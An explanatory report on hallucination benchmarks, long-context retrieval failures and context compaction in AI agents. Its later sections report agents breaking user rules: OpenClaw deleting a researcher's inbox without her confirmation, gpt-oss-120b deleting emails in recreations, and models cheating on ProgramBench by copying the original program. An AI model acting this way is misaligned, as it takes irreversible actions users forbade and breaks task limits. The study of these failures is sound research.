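The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right. It can look alarming if mistaken for the share of all answers that are false. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57%, the highest accuracy of any model at the time. The 86% applies to the 43 questions in every 100 that it didn't get fully right, so it answered about 37 in every 100 wrongly.

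The table shows the same calculation for other models, using figures from Jackson and colleagues, The Decoder and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The numbers are per 100 questions, and the last two columns are approximate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
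| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |

Recalling facts and declining to answer are separate abilities. Gemini 4 Argon answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's earlier model, but gave about a third as many wrong answers. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than either, but almost never declined to answer, despite being instructed to.

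That also suggests that telling a model to be careful isn't enough. But it isn't a full test of the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, because an instruction to answer only when confident is vaguer than a stated threshold and penalty.

Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. GPT-6 Astra scores 63 on accuracy and Gemini 4 Argon scores 50, but Artificial Analysis gives them almost equal overall scores, 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon. With a penalty of 3 points per error, which matches a threshold of 75%, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6. This last comparison is rough, because Astra might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated the larger penalty.

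In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a new version that drops questions most models had come to answer correctly, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but an overall score of 46, which means it answered about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it answered only about 59 of every 100 questions correctly but only about 5 wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

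The company also includes the test in its general ranking of models, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy makes up 10% of the ranking, and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%. If a model gets half of the questions right and declines to answer the rest, guessing on one more question in every 100 would raise its overall result by 0.1 points if the guess is correct and lower it by 0.1 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore improves its expected result only if it is more than 50% sure. The other factual test in the ranking, HLE-Diamond, still counts only correct answers.

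A low hallucination rate can also hide a lack of knowledge. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the older version of *AA-Omniscience* was 1%. It came from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined almost every question. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of the 36 models they first tested.

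*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about entries in a database of linked facts, also found that models with equal accuracy can hallucinate at very different rates. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.80% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined about 31% of the time and Gemma less than 3%. Caution left other models with many questions unanswered. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined nearly half, and gpt-oss-20B declined 56%.

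A refusal is less of a problem for an agent that can look things up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has relatively little knowledge but often declines to answer, may suit work with tools because it can send the questions it can't answer to a search engine. Knowledge in the weights still helps, since a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may be unable to write a useful search query.

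## Why do models miss information that is still in the context window?

When a model's weights are out of date or incomplete, the usual remedy is to put the right information in the context window. This worked well for Vietnam's provinces, when the context contained one short, recent passage, but it works less well when the window also contains hundreds of pages of other text. Suppose the parcel agent has made sixty tool calls since the shopkeeper told it to wait for her confirmation. The software still includes her rule in every request to the model, but the agent may dispatch the parcel anyway.

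Researchers have linked a model's failure to use a fact in its context window to four causes: the fact's position in the window, the length of the whole text, the presence of similar but irrelevant passages, and a lack of shared words between the question and the answer.

### How attention selects among tokens

Most language models are transformers, a design in which each token draws on earlier tokens through a calculation called attention. For the token it is processing, the model computes a list of numbers called a query. Each token it can draw on has a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. The model compares the query with every key and turns the resulting scores into shares:

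score of token i = (query · key of token i) / √d

share of token i = exp(score of token i) / Σ exp(score of token j)

where d is the length of the query and the sum runs over all the tokens the model can draw on. The output is an average of the values, with each value counting in proportion to its share. A model does this many times in parallel and again in every layer, with different queries and keys each time.

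The attention shares add up to 1, so each added token reduces the share left for the others. Suppose one token scores 5 points more than all the others, which have equal scores. With 100 other tokens, it gets 60% of the total. With 10,000, it gets 1.5%. But if it is 12 points ahead, it still gets 94% with 10,000 others. Real scores are much more varied, but this may explain why a close match can keep a large share in a long text while a weak match gets almost none. Passages similar to the relevant one reduce its share further, because their scores are high too.

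*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) points out that attention can technically reach any token in the context equally well. Whether it does so in practice depends on what the model learned in training.

### Position in the window

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models each question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others were on related subjects. They varied where that passage appeared in the list.

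Models answered questions best when the answer was near the beginning or end of the context. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when it received only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% when it received no passages and had to answer from its weights. When it received 20 or 30 passages with the answer in the middle, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

Models may miss information partly because of the order in which they process text. The models in the main experiment can attend only to earlier tokens, so if the question comes last, they process every document before the question. Liu and colleagues tested this by having models find the partner of a given code in a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes. With the matching pair at the worst position in the list, a longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6%. It scored 100% when the researchers put the request before the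 list as well as after it. The same change made little difference to performance on questions about Wikipedia passages.

These models are now old, and later results don't all show the same pattern. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. A model with this pattern would be more likely to miss the shopkeeper's rule, which is in the first message.

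*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the loss of information in the middle of a long context to training that doesn't teach models that any part of the text may matter. It reports that this loss was greatly reduced when a small model, Mistral-7B, was trained on questions whose answers depended on passages of about 128 tokens within contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

More recent models may have largely overcome the effect on simple tasks. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about a sentence placed at one of 11 positions in long documents. Position made no notable difference. Position did matter when models had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. They were most likely to put the different word in the right place if it came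 early.

### Length on its own

A model might do badly on a long text because it can't find the relevant part or because it finds that part but fails to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in maths, general knowledge and programming, split each into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. In a separate run, they told the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

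Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, both when the input was short and when it was about 30,000 tokens long. But its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2% with the longer input.

The essays used as filler in that experiment might have distracted the model. When Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, accuracy still fell. In one example, the problem states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

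Next, they excluded the filler from the attention calculation, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47% when the gap was 30,000 tokens. Across all four tasks, Llama and Mistral 7B lost at least 7.9 points at that length. Competition between tokens is therefore not the whole explanation, since removing the filler from attention would then have restored the original scores.

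Du and colleagues also put the evidence right next to the question, with the blank spaces in front of both. Accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. This experiment removed the distance between evidence and question but kept the filler, while the masking experiment did the reverse. Filler and distance each seem to lower accuracy without the other, so "length alone" in the paper's title covers two different effects. Du and colleagues suggest that a bias in the positions models learn from during training contributes to the decline.

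Du and colleagues established perfect retrieval only for these two small models. They couldn't run the recital test on commercial models because some occasionally refused to recite the evidence. Blank spaces also hurt the commercial models less. GPT-4o added the numbers perfectly at every length but lost 7 points on school maths problems at 30,000 spaces, while Gemini 2.0 improved on the maths.

As a remedy, they had the model copy out the relevant passages, then answer from that copy in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of irrelevant essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's score on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised GPT-4o's scores on a standard set of long-document questions by up to 4 points. The parcel agent could do something similar by copying out the shopkeeper's rules just before it dispatches anything. But if the copy leaves out a rule,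 the model can't recover it from the short prompt.

### Similar text and unfamiliar wording

The simplest test of a long context is to put a sentence, called the needle, in a large amount of unrelated text and ask the model about it. Models do very well at this, but in the usual version the question repeats words from the needle, so the model only has to match them. Chroma notes that people have taken the high scores as a sign that long contexts are largely a solved problem.

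Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions, ranging from close to the question's wording to quite far from it. It measured the distance by turning each text into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists, and computing

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the lists for the question and the needle. It averaged the result over five embedding models and tested each needle at eight input lengths.

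In short inputs, the better models could answer a question even when its wording was quite different from that of the needle, the passage containing the answer. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for these dissimilar needles than for similar ones. The same models had answered the questions in shorter inputs, so the questions themselves weren't too hard.

Chroma also describes a harder test called NoLiMa. One of its questions is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model must get the museum's location from its weights. About 72% of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge like this, so a wrong answer might be a failure of the weights rather than the context.

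Similar but irrelevant passages, known as distractors, caused a different kind of error. In one of Chroma's tests, models had to find the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The distractors included the best tip from a college professor, the worst advice from the classmate, and advice that the narrator no longer considered the best. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further. Some distractors did more harm than others, and these differences grew as the text got longer. Claude models often replied that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one.

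A shop's records contain many distractors. For example, if the shopkeeper wrote "don't wait for me" about an earlier parcel, the agent has to work out which instruction applies to the current one.

All 18 models found the needle more often when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. This is hard to explain, since one might expect an odd sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma suggests that the structure of a text affects the models' attention, but didn't test this.

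Chroma tested how the problem affects chat assistants, using 306 questions about past conversations. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All did much better with the short version. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. Scratch reasoning improved the scores for both versions but didn't close the gap.

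Chroma works on retrieval, which gives a model selected passages instead of everything, so the company benefits if developers conclude that long inputs work badly. But it published its code, and Du and colleagues, who mostly work at universities and Amazon, found a similar decline with different tasks.

### Agents in a growing environment

In all these tests, the researchers chose the text. An agent fills its own context window by calling tools, so it also has to decide what to read and when it has read enough. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests this with 15 office tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable or finding certain products in an online shop.

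The researchers replaced services such as email, calendars and the shop with local copies that they could fill with any amount of data. The instructions for a task stay the same, but a generator can add more courses, messages or products. They measured the size of an environment with scripts that fetched everything an agent would need to read and counted the tokens. They used seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random versions of each task at each size, for a total of 525 cases. A script then checked whether the agent had left the files and databases in the correct final state.

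The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with sizes in thousands of tokens.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
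| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Some of the decline came from truncation rather than attention. When the text no longer fit in a model's window, the software dropped the oldest part, so at 256K several models had lost information altogether. Truncation can't explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash, which had room for more than a million tokens and still fell from 64.0% to 17.3%.

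The longer environments are also harder. A bigger catalogue has more products to check, so an agent has to do more work without making a mistake. Chroma criticises another test, Graphwalks, because its longer inputs are also harder problems. *LOCA-bench* is a good measure of how agents cope with large amounts of data, but it can't show how much of the drop comes from length alone.

Zeng and colleagues found that agents explored too little in the larger environments. For most models, the number of tool calls rose with the size of the environment up to about 96K and then levelled off, although there was still more to read. In one case, an agent had to list all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. The shop had more than 200 products, but the agent fetched only the first 100, found no matches and stopped, leaving the output file empty.

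Zeng and colleagues think the long result led the model to assume it had seen the whole catalogue. The agent may instead have stopped after one page in any environment, which does no harm when a small catalogue fits on one page. Either way, the missing products were never in the context window, so better attention to the text there could at most have helped the agent notice that the list might be incomplete.

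Other errors involved information the model had already received. One agent correctly retrieved a machine's vibration reading of 1.61, then recorded it as 2.46. Another was told to keep the column names of an existing file, but made up new ones without ever opening the file.

The most reliable improvement came from letting the model write a program that calls the tools and returns only the final result. The program can read every page of a catalogue without putting any of them in the context. At 128K, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3%, Gemini 3 Flash's from 21.3% to 30.7% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the feature. Clearing old tool results helped much less. GPT-5.2 gained 1.3 points from it, or one task out of 75.

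Telling the model how much context it had left helped Gemini 3 Flash (33.3%) but hurt DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4.5 also did worse when run in Anthropic's ready-made agent software (26.7%). The software prompted it to delegate work to other agents, and those agents sometimes lacked the tools they needed.

These results contradict the claim that the models of late 2025 no longer had this problem. They don't show whether newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still have it. Some of these newer models have much larger context windows than Claude Opus 4.5.

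### Searches that end too soon

Agents that search the web also tend to stop early. Earlier research on long exchanges, such as *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban and colleagues (2025), dealt mainly with conversations. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues gave four open-weight models difficult questions that can take dozens of searches, with a limit of 100 turns. They left out GPT and Claude models because their developers encrypt the reasoning, which the researchers needed in order to judge how confident a model was when it stopped.

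Xia and colleagues counted a run as ending early if the agent gave up without an answer, or gave a wrong answer while admitting in its reasoning that it couldn't confirm everything. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended early. According to an earlier version of their paper, the model's runs averaged 67,000 tokens, about a third of its context window, and none ran out of space or turns.

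Longer runs ended this way more often, but that alone proves little, because hard questions lead to both long searches and failure. Repeated attempts at the same questions give better evidence. When the models failed on questions they usually got right, they often gave up or settled for an uncertain answer, which was a mistake because they could have solved these questions.

Telling an agent to keep searching barely helped. With up to two such prompts per run, GLM-4.7's rate of early endings fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%. When Xia and colleagues instead kept only the last three turns of the history, early endings almost disappeared, but many more runs reached the limit without an answer. An agent with no record of its failed searches has little reason to give up, and may also repeat them.

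They then compared seven less drastic ways of managing the context. The scores are averages over three sets of questions, and the last column shows how many runs never reached an answer. All figures are percentages.

| Method | What happens to the history | Qwen3.5 score | GLM-4.7 score | Unfinished BrowseComp runs, Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | It all stays | 54.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 |
| Summary by length | The agent summarises it at a set length | 59.3 | 60.4 | 38.0 |
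| Summary by turns | The agent summarises it after 10 turns | 60.7 | 58.2 | 38.4 |
| Summary by progress | The agent summarises it when half of the last 10 turns got nowhere | 59.3 | 60.3 | 37.0 |
| Discard all | At a set length, software removes every tool result but the last | 60.3 | 59.5 | 17.0 |
| Keep latest | Software removes tool results from before the last three turns | 60.1 | 59.9 | 4.2 |
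| Keep latest, with summary | As above, plus a summary at a set length | 62.9 | 60.2 | 17.6 |
| Sub-agents | Other agents do parts of the search and return short results | 64.9 | 57.5 | 30.4 |

All seven methods raised the average score for both models. Sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5 and worst for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues attribute this difference to Qwen3.5 being the stronger agent. For GLM-4.7, they recommend keeping the latest results with a summary, which scored almost as well as the best method and needed fewer tool calls.

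Much of the gain comes from searching for longer. With summaries by length, Qwen3.5 made 58 tool calls per BrowseComp question instead of 22. Out of every 100 runs, about 51 fewer ended early, but only about 12 more produced a correct answer, and 38 hit the limit. Summaries can also lose information that the agent needs later.

If longer searching explains most of the improvement, a developer could use the extra calls for several independent attempts. Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times with the full history, discarded the runs that gave up or were unsure, and took the most common remaining answer. Qwen3.5 scored 69.4% and GLM-4.7 scored 66.6% this way, compared with 64.9% and 64.0% when every run counted. They also applied the same voting to the context-management methods, with up to four runs each. For the same number of tool calls, the best of those methods scored higher than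 repeated full-history searches on the two question sets where runs often ended early. On the third set, where fewer runs ended early, repeated full-history searches did as well or better.

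## What is lost when a context is summarised or a session ends?

Most of the methods that Xia and colleagues compared remove text from the context window so that an agent can keep searching. The parcel agent will need something similar if it works long enough to fill its window. The information it loses will depend on how the software makes room and whether the removed text is saved elsewhere.

### When the window fills

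Truncation would drop the oldest text first, including the message with the shopkeeper's rule. Clearing old tool results keeps her messages, but it can't free enough room if the messages and the agent's writing fill the window by themselves.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex mostly use compaction. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, set out the steps. The software compacts the history when

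window size − length of the history < reserve

In their experiments, the reserve is 10,240 tokens in a working window of 64,000 or 80,000. The software adds a fixed instruction to the end of the history, asking the model to summarise the goal, the work done, unresolved errors and likely next steps. It then starts again from

new context = system prompt + summary + last two steps

where a step is one response by the model together with the tool's reply. When the window fills again, the model summarises the old summary along with everything that came after it.

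That formula leaves out the user's original message, so a rule in that message survives only if the summary repeats it. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) uses almost the same procedure but copies the task instruction word for word into each new context. This would preserve a rule in the shopkeeper's first message, but any rule she added later would still depend on the summary.

According to Salle and colleagues, most software compacts the context only when the window is 90–95% full. Chen and colleagues cite advice from Anthropic to compact much earlier for some kinds of work, at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.

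The longer a context grows before it is summarised, the more the summary leaves out. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four open models summarise histories of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. The summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens for the shortest histories and 3,000 for the longest, or 48% and 3% of the original length. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made little difference.

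The same model also wrote different summaries of the same history. For gpt-oss-120b, the standard deviation of summary length was 20% of the average for a 4,000-token history and 69% for the longest histories. The content also varied more as histories got longer, so whether a particular detail survives is partly luck. Most commercial agents use larger models, which may be more consistent.

### Why a rule is easier to lose than a file

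A model that writes a summary has to predict what the agent will need later. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the resulting code failed its tests. About 90% of the failures they found were omissions, which are simpler but hard to detect because nothing in the summary contradicts the history. A summary can also present a guess as an established fact.

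The parcel agent can reopen the order form if a summary leaves out the address, but it has no second copy of the rule to wait, and nothing in the summary suggests that a rule is missing. The agent can also dispatch the parcel without the rule. Salle and colleagues suggest that this makes rules vulnerable, because a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task.

### Task scores under compaction

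Salle and colleagues ran four models in OpenCode, an open-source agent scaffold, to find out how much compaction harms long tasks. A scaffold is the software around a model that runs its tool calls and manages its context. Because all four models ran in the same scaffold, differences in tools or standing instructions couldn't affect the comparison.

The experiments used tasks from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch, and the experiments included three of its 20 papers. In ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, and the experiments included two of those programs. In PostTrainBench, the agent has ten hours to train a small language model for a particular test, and the experiments included six combinations of model and test. Each task ran twice in each configuration.

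They first varied the trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its context an average of about 28 times per run, GPT-5.4 15 times and Claude Opus 4.6 five times. At the highest, each averaged two or fewer. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest trigger and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards, while its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely filled enough of its window to trigger compaction.

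The table shows how five compaction strategies affected PaperBench scores with the trigger at 160,000 tokens. "Similar" means close to the score with self-summarisation.

| Strategy | What the software does | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summarisation | Has the model summarise its own history | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Tool-output pruning | Also replaces old tool results with a placeholder | Similar | Similar | Similar |
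| Filesystem offloading | Also saves the full history to a file and tells the agent where it is | Similar | Similar | 0.24 |
| Reasoning removal | Deletes older reasoning before the model writes its summary | Similar | 0.43 | Similar |
| Small-model summary | Has Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | Similar | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No strategy clearly beat self-summarisation on any benchmark. Removing reasoning appeared harmless with Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered GPT-5.4's score by 16 points, so a developer who tested only on Opus would miss the loss. Claude Haiku's summaries may have suited Claude Opus because Anthropic makes both models. GPT-5.3-Codex's poor result with a saved history is harder to explain, because the history file contains everything the summary leaves out.

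Each PaperBench score comes from only about six runs, two for each of three papers, so small differences between scores mean little. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid submission. For the models with million-token windows, the highest trigger for summarising was only 38% of the window, so the experiment doesn't cover summaries of nearly full windows.

Salle and colleagues call these benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent can reread its work from disk.

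### Rules that disappear

The first message in ProgramBench also gives the agent three rules that it can't recover from its files. The agent must not copy the original program or use the internet, and it must write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check which of these rules each summary still contained. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing Claude's labels, and the two sets mostly agreed.

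On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the model was explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so once a rule is missing, it has no source to restore it from.

Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 of the rules, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. This difference between models may explain part of the increase in missing rules over a run. Claude compacts less often, so the later summaries probably come mostly from the GPT models, which left out more than one rule from the start.

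In real work, users add instructions as they go, so Salle and colleagues studied 44 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between people and coding agents. They extracted 269 instructions that still applied when the software compacted the context. The summaries that followed preserved 81% of these instructions and lost 19%. They lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. With a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge, the overall loss was 24.5%, but the broad pattern was the same.

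It is less clear how often agents break a rule because the summary omitted it. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the summary had omitted it, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) where the summary had kept it. In SWE-chat, where an instruction came up again, agents violated 7 of 24 omitted instructions (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). The rate was higher for omissions in both datasets, but either difference could be due to chance.

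Salle and colleagues write that cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, which would mean that losing rules in compaction didn't cause it. Their detailed counts support this only for Claude Opus 4.6, which cheated before the first compaction in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule. The two GPT models did so in just one of 21 such runs. But their summaries omitted most rules almost every time, so a violation after an omission doesn't show that the omission caused it.

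### Why another test found much greater losses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that only 17% of user constraints survived compaction on average. Their test suite, ConPact (cited as COMPINT by Salle and colleagues), covers "side constraints", instructions that limit how an agent does a task without changing the goal. They wrote 15 of these and added them one at a time to the first user message of histories about 100,000 tokens long. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the compacted version still contained the constraint.

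Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from what each study counted. More than a third of the SWE-chat instructions specified what to build. Summaries usually keep such instructions, and ConPact doesn't count them. About 64% of the SWE-chat instructions about how to work and what to leave alone survived, and these are more comparable to ConPact's.

For one of its three scenarios, ConPact joins about 128 separate ChatGPT conversations into a single history, so a constraint from the first conversation may have little to do with the later ones. But in a real session, the user's instructions usually concern the work that the model is summarising.

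The artificial histories can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that were already present in coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Their tests mostly used small open models, while people produced the SWE-chat sessions with Claude Code. Two of their methods didn't use model-written summaries, and one of these kept only the last five turns, so it couldn't preserve a rule from the first message of a long conversation. Retention with GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model they tested for compaction, ranged from 6.7% to 98%, and the joined-up chats were the hardest.

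Users can make a constraint a little more likely to survive a summary. With one summary prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate for gpt-oss-120b from 24.4% to 38.3% in conversations with tool use. Constraints near the end of the history usually survived more often than those at the start, which Wang and colleagues think is because they are closer to the request for a summary. Repeating a constraint also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

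### The deleted inbox

The study began with an incident in February 2026, when Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, let the open-source agent OpenClaw work on her email. In a post reported by Fortune (2026), she said it deleted her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

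Her explanation, quoted by Willison (2026), is that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but not to act until she said so. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

Nobody has published the summary, so this remains Yue's diagnosis. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against her account, because her question had just repeated the rule. A better reason for caution is that Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's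 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and a similar instruction. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a message prompted it to continue without authorising it to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The constraint was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the other 25 (8%).

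This is stronger evidence than the ProgramBench data that losing rules leads to harmful actions, because the agent gets a chance to break the rule almost immediately. However, the sessions aren't fully independent, because they combine 20 random seeds with five versions of the message. Repeating the rule in that message reduced the number of sessions with deletions, but only to 13. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting emails. With a summary like that, the agent sees a reminder of the rule alongside a task that calls for deletion.

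### What saved memory restores

When a session ends, its context is lost unless the software has saved it. Saved memory is text that the software keeps outside the window and supplies again later. After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw wrote a rule in a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* says the file's contents effectively survive compaction. A shopkeeper could use such a file to start every session with her rule about confirmation.

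Memory restores the words but not the circumstances in which someone wrote them. Yue had asked the agent to wait before changing one inbox. The rule it saved requires approval for bulk operations on email, messages, calendars and "anything external". She may well have wanted that after losing her emails, but the rule is much broader than her request and has no end date. If the parcel agent saved the rule to wait in the same way, it could hold up every later order, including ones the shopkeeper expected it to send at once.

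Old instructions can also be hard to find and remove. Yue couldn't be sure that she had deleted every "be proactive" line, and any that remained would have affected sessions where she never mentioned it. Facts in saved notes can go out of date, as in the *STALE* tests.

A saved rule still reaches the model as text in the context window, and the model can ignore it. The agent's promise to Yue that it wouldn't happen again therefore had little value. Saving the rule to a file made it more likely to be in the context next time, but didn't guarantee that the agent would follow it.

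### Keeping rules outside the summary

Wang and colleagues propose a narrower kind of memory for use within a session. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and adds any constraints it finds to a list, which the software attaches to the end of every summary. Between 90% and 95% of the constraints reached the list. To test the effect on behaviour, they asked a model to choose between two actions, one of which broke a constraint. It chose correctly about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, which is close to guessing, and 93–96% with the list.

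When Wang and colleagues' summary prompt specifically told models to preserve constraints, fewer than 40% of them survived in the chat histories, compared with 90% for the list.

The basic method only adds constraints. After the shopkeeper confirms the order, the list would still contain the rule to wait, so the agent would have to work out from the rest of its context that the rule no longer applied. The small model also reads only user messages, so it would miss a restriction in a document that the agent opened with a tool.

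Keeping all the user's messages word for word would avoid the risk that a small model misses something. This needn't take much room in agent work, where most of the text comes from tools and the model. ConPact's tool-use histories contain an average of nine user turns out of 120. Keeping every message would be less practical in a long chat, or when users paste in whole documents.

Chen and colleagues check the summary before the agent relies on it. Their system lets the agent carry on with the full history while another process writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with the agent's next few steps and corrects the summary if it left out something those steps depended on. This improved accuracy by up to 8.8 points on coding and web-search tasks. In the coding tasks, 88% of errors first showed up within three steps of compaction. The system may be less useful for a rule that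 doesn't matter until much later, such as one the parcel agent needs when it dispatches the parcel on Tuesday, after compacting its context on Monday.

### Training models to summarise

Better summaries improve results. When Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries, the score on SWE-bench Verified varied from 49.0% to 55.5%. They then used reinforcement learning to train models to both act and summarise, rewarding the actions and the summaries that led to the final code if it passed its tests.

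A summary written early in a run has a less certain effect on the outcome than the last few actions, so its credit has to be smaller. Li and colleagues calculate

credit = (γλ)^N × credit within the segment

where a segment is a stretch of work or a summary, N is the number of tokens the model writes in later segments, and γλ is slightly below 1. Without this correction, the training would treat every segment as if the result came immediately after it.

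The trained GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4% of the SWE-bench tasks, 6.6 points more than the original model with compaction. Some of that gain presumably came from extra practice at coding. GLM-5.2's developers have since used the method to train it.

Passing the tests is a distant and noisy signal of whether one summary was good. Jiang and colleagues add a more direct one, which compares the model's next actions under the summary with what it would have done with the full history. For each token, they compute

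distortion = Σ p log(p / q)

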